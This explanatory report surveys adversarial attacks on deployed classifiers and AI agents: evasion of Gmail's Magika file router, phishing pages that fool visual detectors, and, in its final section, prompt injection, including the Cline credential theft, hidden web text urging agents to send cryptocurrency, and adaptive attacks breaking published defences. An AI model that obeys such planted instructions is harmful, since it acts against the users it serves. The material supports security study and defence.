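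The researchers tried adversarial training, in which they trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes altered by attacks computed against the public model. Nearly every attack still succeeded once it changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% with the ten-byte version and to below 90% with the 15-byte version. Google routes hundreds of billions of files a week, so a drop of two percentage points could mean billions more errors.

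Similarity unpairing changes the public model instead. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, designed it for companies that release a small version of a private model. Attacks transfer well when the gradients of two models point in similar directions, so the designer fine-tunes the public model to minimise

classification loss + λ × similarity between the two models' gradients

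where λ sets how much weight the second term gets. In the 2022 experiments, penalising similarity cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 80% and raised the number of queries it needed from about 46 to 842. With Magika, unpairing hardly affected accuracy and helped against attackers who had only the public model. It gave much less protection once they trained more models with the same formula.

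### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Attackers had overcome the defence of changing which bytes the model reads because there were few enough plausible choices to cover with substitutes. Nasr and colleagues needed a file-processing method with far more possible versions, and took one from cryptography. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a widely used cipher that scrambles data 16 bytes at a time, using repeated rounds of substituting, moving and mixing bytes, controlled by a secret key.

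The defended model divides its 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks, b₁ to b₉₆, and applies one round of AES to each with the same key K:

input to the network = AES₁(b₁; K), AES₁(b₂; K), … , AES₁(b₉₆; K)

The network trains on files scrambled with this key and learns to recognize each type in its scrambled form. An attacker can still alter any byte of the file but does not know how the change will affect the network's input. A substitute model trained with another key is of little help, because the same change affects that model's input differently.

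The amount of scrambling is a compromise. In standard AES, changing one byte of a block affects four of its 16 bytes after one round and all 16 after two. The researchers reported that one round did not heavily affect accuracy, since the network can still recognise a block that differs slightly from those it has seen. More rounds lowered accuracy significantly in the tests, probably because similar files soon have little in common. The researchers also tried making each block depend on the one before, but this lowered accuracy more.

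One round of AES can work here, though it would be far too weak to protect a secret message, because the attacker never sees the scrambled bytes, only what Gmail does with the file. The extra step adds less than a microsecond per file.

To test the defence, the researchers simulated an attacker who knew everything except the private model's key and parameters. This attacker trained 512 substitute models, each with its own key and random seed, and looked for changes that fooled them all. The attack succeeded 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. Some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes, because the model also makes errors when someone changes many bytes at random. Google then deployed the defence in Gmail.

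This is good evidence that the public model no longer gives attackers much of an advantage, but weaker evidence that the router is now hard to fool. A real attacker could use more than 50 bytes, since most common binary formats can hold more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file without the recipient noticing. The simulated attacker also had 512 substitutes, whereas the attack on the earlier defence used up to 4,096. An attacker who could query the private model directly did better than one who relied on transfer. Nasr and colleagues did not measure how hard it is to fool the specialised scanners, so it is uncertain whether the router is still easier to fool than they are.

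The defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle in that the method is public and only the key and parameters are secret. Anyone who obtained both, such as a dishonest employee, could still use the white-box attack. Google would then have to choose a new key and train a new model, because the network works only with the key it was trained on.

### Testing after deployment

Seven of the ten people who wrote up the attack had also helped to develop Magika. Because they worked at Google, they could get permission to test Gmail, use Magika's own test files and deploy a defence before publishing. An outsider could have devised the attack from the public model but could not have repaired Gmail. When Jana and Shmatikov tested Gmail's scanner in 2012, they couldn't see how it worked, so they could report which attacks succeeded but not which part of the system had failed.

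The study appeared in October 2025, about 20 months after Google released the parameters, and by then Gmail was already relying on Magika. The team found the weakness before anyone had reported an attack, but a designer following the proactive loop would have looked for it before putting the model into service. Google already had the parameters, test files and expertise to do so.

The researchers did not report searching for earlier abuse. In 2024, Fratantonio and colleagues wrote that Magika had been in production for more than six months with "no significant concerns to be reported". As with the Cylance bypass, this is weak evidence that nobody had abused the flaw, because a successful attack would not trigger an alert. Google could have run a second file-type detector on a sample of stored attachments and examined the disagreements, although most would probably have been harmless errors.

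Attackers had a motive, but they also had simpler methods than the gradient attack. *Masquerading*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, describes editing a file's opening bytes or its extension to get past checks. *The Mimic Octopus* describes phishing campaigns that deliberately damaged documents so that email filters missed them, while programs such as Microsoft Word could still repair and open them. This fits the view that real attackers seldom compute gradients. Probably nobody used the gradient attack on Gmail before the fix, but no published evidence rules it out.

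### Whether to publish a security model

Nasr and colleagues conceded that releasing Magika may have made attacks easier, but argued that openness also lets researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Their own study supports this only modestly, because Google's employees could have tested the model without releasing it. The stronger argument for openness is that secrecy often fails. Jana and Shmatikov found dozens of flaws in commercial scanners, many with an automated testing program, without seeing the source code. In the Magika experiments, keeping only the parameters secret gave little protection against attackers who could train enough substitute models.

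Google compromised by keeping one model public and protecting a private one with a secret key. This helps Gmail's users but not the organisations that run the public version, on which the white-box attack should still work in some form. Google's *Magika* repository lists VirusTotal and abuse.ch, another service that collects malware, among the projects that have integrated it. Google released version 1.0 in November 2025. *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported over a million downloads a month and gains in speed, accuracy and the number of file types, but did not mention resistance to attack.

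Other developers can use the published defence code, but they need to train a model with their own key. Google did not release its training data, though it offered to help others collect similar files. The researchers withheld their attack code from the public but invited universities to request it. Withholding the code may delay less skilled attackers, but an expert could adapt the published methods that the attack uses.

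Other security products also commonly route files by type. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), of the security firm CrowdStrike, wrote in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* that the detected type may determine whether a second detector checks a file for malware. They proposed a classifier for text files that is about four times as fast as Magika and more accurate on average. It reads up to eight kilobytes of each file, over five times as much as the original Magika, but an attacker who knows which bytes it reads can still target those bytes.

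## How attackers actually evade phishing detectors

Google employees computed the gradients that helped get a malicious PDF through Gmail. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether criminals work this way too by studying phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal visitors' passwords. The idea for the study followed a July 2022 seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess", according to a 2023 presentation by Apruzzese and colleagues.

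The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports by searching for "evasion" and six by searching for "adversarial machine learning". They found no evidence in the database of an attacker using gradients. But people can report only the attacks they notice, so the researchers also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector.

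### One hundred suspicious pages

The company's detector combined several image classifiers. One identified logos, another compared a page's appearance with that of known sites, and another looked for login forms. The detector gave each page a phishing score, acted automatically when the score was clear, and sent uncertain cases to human analysts. An attacker could not query it directly and would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own page and wait to see whether the product blocked it.

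Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 screenshots of these pages to find 100 that could be adversarial examples. They rejected the others as merely unlike the training data, for example because a company had introduced a new logo. The table shows what they found in the 100 pages.

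| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. The most common tactics interfere with software that reads text in images, which phishers have been doing for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably had not computed gradients, since these easier methods worked.

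The conclusion is plausible, but the sample could easily have missed evidence against it because it contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. A successful attack gives a page a low phishing score, so the detector lets it through and no analyst looks at it. Some of the attacks on image classifiers described earlier can be set to produce confident errors. The researchers also picked the pages by eye and might have overlooked changes too small to see.

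A screenshot of a phishing page also doesn't show how the attacker made it. A program could try hundreds of ways to blur or crop a logo and keep the one the detector scores lowest, and the result would look like guesswork. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that only the attacker could confirm which method was used. In their presentation, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

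In the study, simple tactics were enough to confuse a commercial detector, at least to the point where it needed human help. The study covers only one company in one month and does not show how many such pages reached victims.

### Later field evidence

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar tactics in a much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and used them to test seven detectors from the research literature, all of which compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. The detectors did much worse on these pages than on the curated collections their designers had used. One, PhishZoo, seemed to catch 78% of phishing pages, but it also flagged 93% of legitimate ones.

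Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 failures by hand. In many, phishers had simply removed a logo, changed its colours, or written "FACEBOOK" where the real site has "facebook". Some pages lacked the login form that a detector had to find before continuing. Others had logos or screenshots that were close to legitimate ones in feature space. An optimisation program could be used to produce this similarity, but it can also happen by accident, and the phishers may never have heard of these research detectors.

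To remove error pages and other clutter from this sample, the researchers grouped similar screenshots and kept only groups of more than 20. This preserved over 90% of the screenshots but would have discarded a page that someone had carefully made for a single use. When Ji and colleagues themselves computed adversarial changes to logos, the changes fooled several detectors, including ones they had not been computed for. These detectors therefore have the weakness that laboratory attacks exploit, whether or not phishers have used it.

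For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues spent ten months collecting phishing emails that had passed every security layer at five companies before a recipient reported them. To analyse the emails, they had to build a tool to overcome cloaking, in which a site shows the phishing page to likely victims and something harmless to automated visitors. Even a very good classifier can't detect a cloaked page, because it never receives the page. The sample doesn't include emails that also fooled their recipients.

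In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) reviewed attacks published since 2022. An outsider normally cannot see an intrusion detector's decisions, so has no feedback to guide a search for traffic that evades it. Any change to the traffic must also survive the steps that turn it into features, and leave the intrusion working. In their experiments, regular retraining on recent traffic weakened gradient attacks even without adversarial examples in the training data. These obstacles make gradient attacks on intrusion detectors unlikely, though the evidence is about how hard such attacks are and does not come from observing intruders.

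### More than one obstacle

A classifier is rarely the only thing in an attacker's way. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe the platform's defence against spam as four layers:

- The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It stops attacks that send many queries in a short time.
- The access layer checks whether the sender obtained the account legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts.
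- The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very quickly or contacting people in odd patterns.
- The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a neural network that detects nudity.

Most laboratory attacks target only the last of these layers. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit, and the system may respond differently to the same post at different times. An attacker who searches for a better input by trial and error would therefore get very unreliable feedback.

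The activity layer relies on each spam post earning almost nothing. Few people buy fake sunglasses, so a spammer has to post a great deal, which makes the spammer easier to spot. Someone who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch but makes little money. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who needs only one success, such as a phisher after a particular executive's password. The description also comes from the company itself and gives no figures for how much each layer stops.

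### An evasion contest

The 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition tested what skilled people do when they can query a detector freely. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by rewriting the pages' HTML, the code that describes a page, without changing how the pages looked. A page evaded a detector if its phishing probability fell below 0.1, and contestants could see the exact probabilities. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had used.

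| Place | Queries | Days of first and last submission | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 31 and 42 | Two Kaspersky researchers with detailed knowledge of HTML |
| 2nd | 343 | 31 and 41 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | 5 and 12 | One person, also relying on expertise |
| 4th | 9,982 | 17 and 42 | Probably automated |

Researchers often measure how much effort an attack takes by counting queries, and by that measure the winners were about 30 times as efficient as the fourth-place team. Apruzzese and colleagues objected that query counts leave out human work. The third-place contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days, while the winners finished on the last day. Elapsed time is also a rough measure, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did.

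The contest is weaker evidence that attackers prefer expertise to algorithms. The winners had planned to train copies of the detectors, but dropped the idea because training them takes many queries and the leaders had used so few. The rules therefore discouraged automation. A criminal who can easily make many queries might well prefer the fourth team's method, which probably took little human effort.

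A malware contest in 2020 gave a similar but clearer result. Defenders first submitted detectors, and attackers then had to get 50 malicious programs past them. The best defence inspected files and also watched for suspicious sequences of queries, and it stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector, mainly by hiding each one inside another program, which requires no gradients.

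Published research is rather different from what attackers do in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending learning systems that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. The review left out machine-learning conferences, where many of the best-known attacks appeared. Of the 88 papers, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a deployed system. Over a quarter did not mention cost, and only three gave a figure in dollars. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar complaint about image research.

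### What practitioners report

In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Practitioners have reported nothing on that scale. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of people who build machine learning systems, found some cases of evasion and poisoning, but fewer than ordinary security incidents. The true number of attacks could be higher, since a company that does not monitor its models is unlikely to notice an attack on them.

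Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that most lacked the means to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks. The organisations worried most about poisoning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a later interview study that attributed low awareness to developers putting functionality ahead of security.

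Some experts have considered the threat but given it low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, pointed out in a public discussion in July 2022 that plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors, and asked, "why prioritize this one?" Battista Biggio, one of the researchers behind the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, replied that automated searches could still reveal blind spots and make attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both were right, because Berlin had mass attacks in mind and researchers often study subtle ones.

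In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could do to their systems. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion. Another 34.6% described one where an outsider could submit inputs but did not have the model. The table compares the number of queries these systems allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

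| Queries | Practitioners whose system allows this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few systems set a limit in that range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against roughly a quarter of the systems, mainly those with no limit. Human experts may need far fewer. The contest winners used 320 queries, or about 46 per detector for all ten pages, so a limit just under 100 might not have stopped them.

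Research on poisoning also made generous assumptions about what attackers could do. Of 16 papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, while at most 11% of practitioners took that much of their data from public sources. This mismatch is less reassuring now, because a later study found that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model.

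The researchers recruited participants through social media and professional networks, and only 14% worked for cybersecurity companies. The percentages therefore describe AI systems in general and may be quite different for phishing detectors. They also describe what outsiders could do, without measuring how often anyone tried.

### The case against robust models

If attacks are rare and robust models are less accurate, most companies may be better off without them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, made this argument with a simple model of costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are adversarial attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one gets attacked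 inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models then cost the same when

cₐ × p × (A − z) = cₙ × (1 − p) × z

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents by resisting attacks, and the right side is the harm from its additional ordinary errors. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation simplifies to z = p × A. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model breaks even if it loses 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, it breaks even at a loss of about 8.7 points.

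Real robust models do worse than the formula assumes. The adversarially trained photograph classifier of 2017 lost 7.9 points of accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, that model would be worth using only if attacks made up at least about 15% of inputs. In the phishing study, there were perhaps 200 evasive pages in a month, at most roughly 0.1% of all pages, but that estimate leaves out pages the detector confidently allowed.

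To fill this gap, Raff and colleagues recommend that people review a random sample of the system's decisions, including those it was sure about. Reviewers only have to decide whether a page is phishing, not work out how an attacker made it. If they examine 3,000 random pages and find none that the detector wrongly allowed, the company can be about 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than 0.1% of pages. Other recommended measures include making users register before they can query a model, adding hand-written rules, and retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working.

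To support the argument, Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real attacks, most from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In one, criminals defeated a facial-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office. They used stolen photographs to make deepfakes, AI-generated videos in which the victims' faces moved convincingly, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest checking fingerprints instead, or registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

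This case supports them well. The system recognised the faces correctly, so training it to withstand small changes to an image would have made no difference. A key would have stopped the fraud, because a video cannot forge a digital signature. Fingerprints are less convincing, because simulated copies worked so well in the 2014 tests. The case also shows that criminals will use sophisticated AI when the reward is large enough.

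Another of the eight attacks was on a spam filter sold by Proofpoint. The filter added information about its scoring to the emails it processed, and researchers used this to train a copy of the model and find messages that would pass. Raff and colleagues thought no specific remedy was needed, because the product had other layers that the researchers had not attacked. This argument is weaker, because it relies on the vendor's account of its own product, and nobody showed that the other layers would have caught the messages. Leaving the scoring information out of the emails is an ordinary measure that could still have helped, because the researchers would have had much less to train a copy on.

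Raff and colleagues accept that some systems may need robust models. They considered robust training one of the few workable answers to the Cylance bypass, because anyone could buy the scanner and reverse-engineer it. They also recommend considering it for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. Gmail's file-type classifier was another candidate for robust training because its parameters were public, but Google protected it with a secret key instead of adversarial training.

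Some of their other judgements look too confident. They rated poisoning as unrealistic in the same year that researchers showed how to buy control of thousands of training images for $60. They also estimated that robust training requires 100 to over 1,000 times more computation, while the seven-step training described earlier takes about eight times as much as ordinary training.

Making a classifier more robust may sometimes reduce its accuracy very little. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of an intrusion detector and found that networks with fewer layers and fewer input features were harder to attack. One simple network resisted attacks better than deeper ones that had undergone adversarial training, and was still almost perfect on normal traffic. They used only standard gradient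 attacks on feature values, so an adaptive attack might be more effective.

### How long simple tactics will last

The break-even formula treats the share of attacks as fixed, but attackers choose their methods according to what works. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of pages that get past a detector with a simple method and a better one, v what a successful page earns, and c₁ and c₂ the cost of making each page. Switching to the better method pays when

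(s₂ − s₁) × v > c₂ − c₁

Suppose a successful phishing page earns an attacker $50, and pages with a blurred logo succeed 60% of the time, while those with an optimised logo succeed 90% of the time. The optimised logo then earns up to $15 more per page on average. If the company trains its detector to recognise blurred logos and their success rate falls to 10%, that advantage rises to $40. Each improvement against simple tactics makes advanced ones more attractive. Raff and colleagues accept this, and warn that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest route into companies that improve only their ordinary security.

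Attackers may also switch because the better method gets easier to use. According to Berlin, the hard part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise, not computing an adversarial example. Phishers can already buy something similar. Gannon (2025), in *Phishing Kits Uncovered*, reports that many evasion methods come built into phishing kits. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes kits that automatically vary a page's layout, logos and colours. One, called NakedPages, changes the page's title every time the page loads and encodes the login form's text. Both sources come from security companies with products to sell, but the features they describe are easy to check.

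Kits matter because the seller does the engineering once and every buyer shares the cost. A seller could go further by adding an optimiser, and researchers have published much of what that requires. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that existing optimisers can produce adversarial examples automatically and on a large scale. An attacker may not need gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone attacking a file-type classifier could make random changes and keep the best. AI agents have also made such attacks cheaper to write, and have broken some published image defences for a few dollars.

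The attacker would still need feedback, which the commercial detector gave only slowly and Facebook's layers obscure. A phisher could instead practise on a detector that runs on their own computer and hope that the attack also works on the real target. The page also has to fool people, which limits how far anyone can distort a logo, but this limit may not be very strict. *From ML to LLM* (2024) tested detectors on pages made by PhishOracle, a research tool that automatically generates altered phishing pages. Many of the pages deceived people in a user study. Detection rates also dropped, though a detector built on a language model that can read images was more robust than the others.

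## Instructions planted in what AI agents read

In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for its user, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. For example, an agent asked to summarise the morning's email might also send private files to a stranger because one of the emails contained instructions to do so.

Agents are vulnerable because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the material the agent reads all reach the model as one body of text. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes this as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Programmers can mark text in a database query as data, so that the database never executes it, but language models have no equally reliable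 marker.

### How injection differs from evasion

Let s be the developer's instructions, u the user's request, d the material the agent reads and z the text that the attacker adds to it. The attacker looks for the z that maximises

P( the actions A(s, u, d + z) achieve the attacker's goal )

where A is the agent. Someone evading a spam filter or a malware scanner writes the whole input and wants one wrong label. Someone planting an injection controls only z, usually cannot see s or u, and has to get the agent to act against both. The possible gain is much larger, because the result is an action, such as a payment or a deleted file.

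A hijacked agent may understand the planted text perfectly and still give it authority it should not have, whereas a filter that accepts disguised spam has misjudged the message. There is also no obvious perturbation set. An altered photograph has to look the same to a person, but z can be any text of any length, often in a part of the page that nobody sees.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get round the developer's restrictions. The two attacks use similar techniques, and researchers often test them together, but the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user.

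### From warning to exploitation

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after public demonstrations that text typed into an application could override its developer's instructions. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, in which an attacker needs access only to something the application will read, not to the application itself. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4, and warned of data theft and of injections that spread from one system to the next.

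The first real attack is difficult to date because a hijacked agent may leave no sign that anything went wrong. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later reported its first case of someone using planted text to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, reportedly from December 2025. People were therefore planting instructions for their own gain by 2025, more than two years after the warning by Greshake and colleagues.

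The best-documented attack with wider consequences involved Cline, a popular AI coding tool. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up an agent to sort the problem reports that people file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer where it worked. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that an attacker could therefore plant an instruction in a report and, through a shared store of temporary files, obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

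The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately to Cline on January 1, 2026. According to his timeline in *Clinejection*, three further attempts to reach the company brought no useful answer, and between January 31 and February 3 there were signs that someone else was exploiting the weakness. Khan published on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The company then tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

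That version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is not malicious, and a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) judged the overall impact low, but the attacker could have used the same access to deliver malware. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection. Khan called it the most obvious route but could not confirm it.

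The case also bears on the dispute about disclosure, in which Rescorla had doubted that attackers often rediscover flaws that researchers keep quiet about. Someone apparently rediscovered this flaw within about a month of Khan's private report, using techniques that were already public, although that person may have been another researcher.

### What is on the web now

Two large searches suggest that planted instructions are rare on ordinary web pages and mostly crude. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had a language model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the instructions they found were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or requests that AI programs stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete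 files, but the researchers thought the destructive ones were unlikely to work. The number classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media and all private email, where an attacker could choose a particular victim.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the injections used a few recurring templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models followed the instructions less often when the input preserved the page's structure.

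More determined attackers have appeared since. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, which could matter as much as phishing kits do.

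Attackers still target spam filters, and some now do it with a technique borrowed from attacks on language models. Microsoft's security team searched email for a way of hiding injections in invisible characters, and its detections jumped from about 21,000 messages on February 8 to over 1.3 million the next day. The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026) explains that the senders were putting the characters inside ordinary words to get phishing past the filters, much as spammers once wrote "V i a g r a".

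Researchers continue to find weaknesses faster than developers can remove them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July. In September, OpenAI disclosed injections that copy themselves, much as Greshake and colleagues had warned. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the planted text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. This happened only in simulations.

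Few people working on the problem expect a complete fix soon. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Gavish wrote for Google that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from (2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

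### NIST's hijacking test

In January 2025, before any of these incidents, NIST showed how much a test with old attacks can underestimate the danger. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, workplace chat and banking tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each trial, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across planted instructions to do a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

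The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They measured success on office tasks they had held back, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to design it. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know much about the agent's surroundings.

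The testers also examined five harmful tasks separately. The average success rate was 57%, but both the success rate and the potential damage varied widely between tasks. For instance, running a malicious program had a high success rate and could give the attacker control of the user's computer, while sending a harmless email to a stranger would do little damage.

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attacker may also gain by trying again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

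1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. When NIST's testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost exactly 100%. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, and repetition helped mainly with those that already worked some of the time.

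Newer models are still vulnerable to planted instructions. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though much more often against some than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was rare.

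### Twelve defences re-tested

In October 2025, a team that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, who had also worked on the Gmail attack, applied the same approach to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed set of attacks or a general-purpose attack not adapted to the defence.

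The team used four kinds of adaptive attack. Each one generates texts, scores the results, uses the best texts to generate better ones, and repeats.

- In the gradient attack, a program estimates which changes of wording would help most. This is unreliable for text, because words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can.
- In the learning attack, a language model proposes texts and the team trains it further on the scores they receive.
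- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most successful texts over many generations, much like the genetic search for evasive PDFs.
- In the human attack, over 500 people competed online to defeat the defences.

The table gives the highest success rates reported for the automated attacks. The defences were not all tested the same way, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

| Approach | Defences | Attack success |
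|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

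Among the defences that add instructions, Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. In static tests, they had let through as few as 1% of attacks. The filters failed partly because many successful injections looked like routine workplace notices. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of legitimate text.

The defense MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the action probably came from planted text. Keeping the design secret would have helped only a little, because search defeated MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

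The human contestants succeeded in every scenario they tried. On a selected subset, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, as a group, 100%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a defence counted as broken if any one of several hundred people got through. Even so, a designer who runs only automated attacks will miss some weaknesses.

The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the search for attacks that beat filters used each filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. The results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how soon a criminal would defeat them. The team still recommended filters as one part of a larger defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Judging by the two web searches, most attacks now on public pages are unsophisticated.

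Willison objected in January 2025 that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security, because an attacker needs only one success to steal the data. By the formula above, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against such a filter has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The argument is strongest when attempts are easy to make and one success is very damaging, as with a company's confidential files.

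### Training on known attacks

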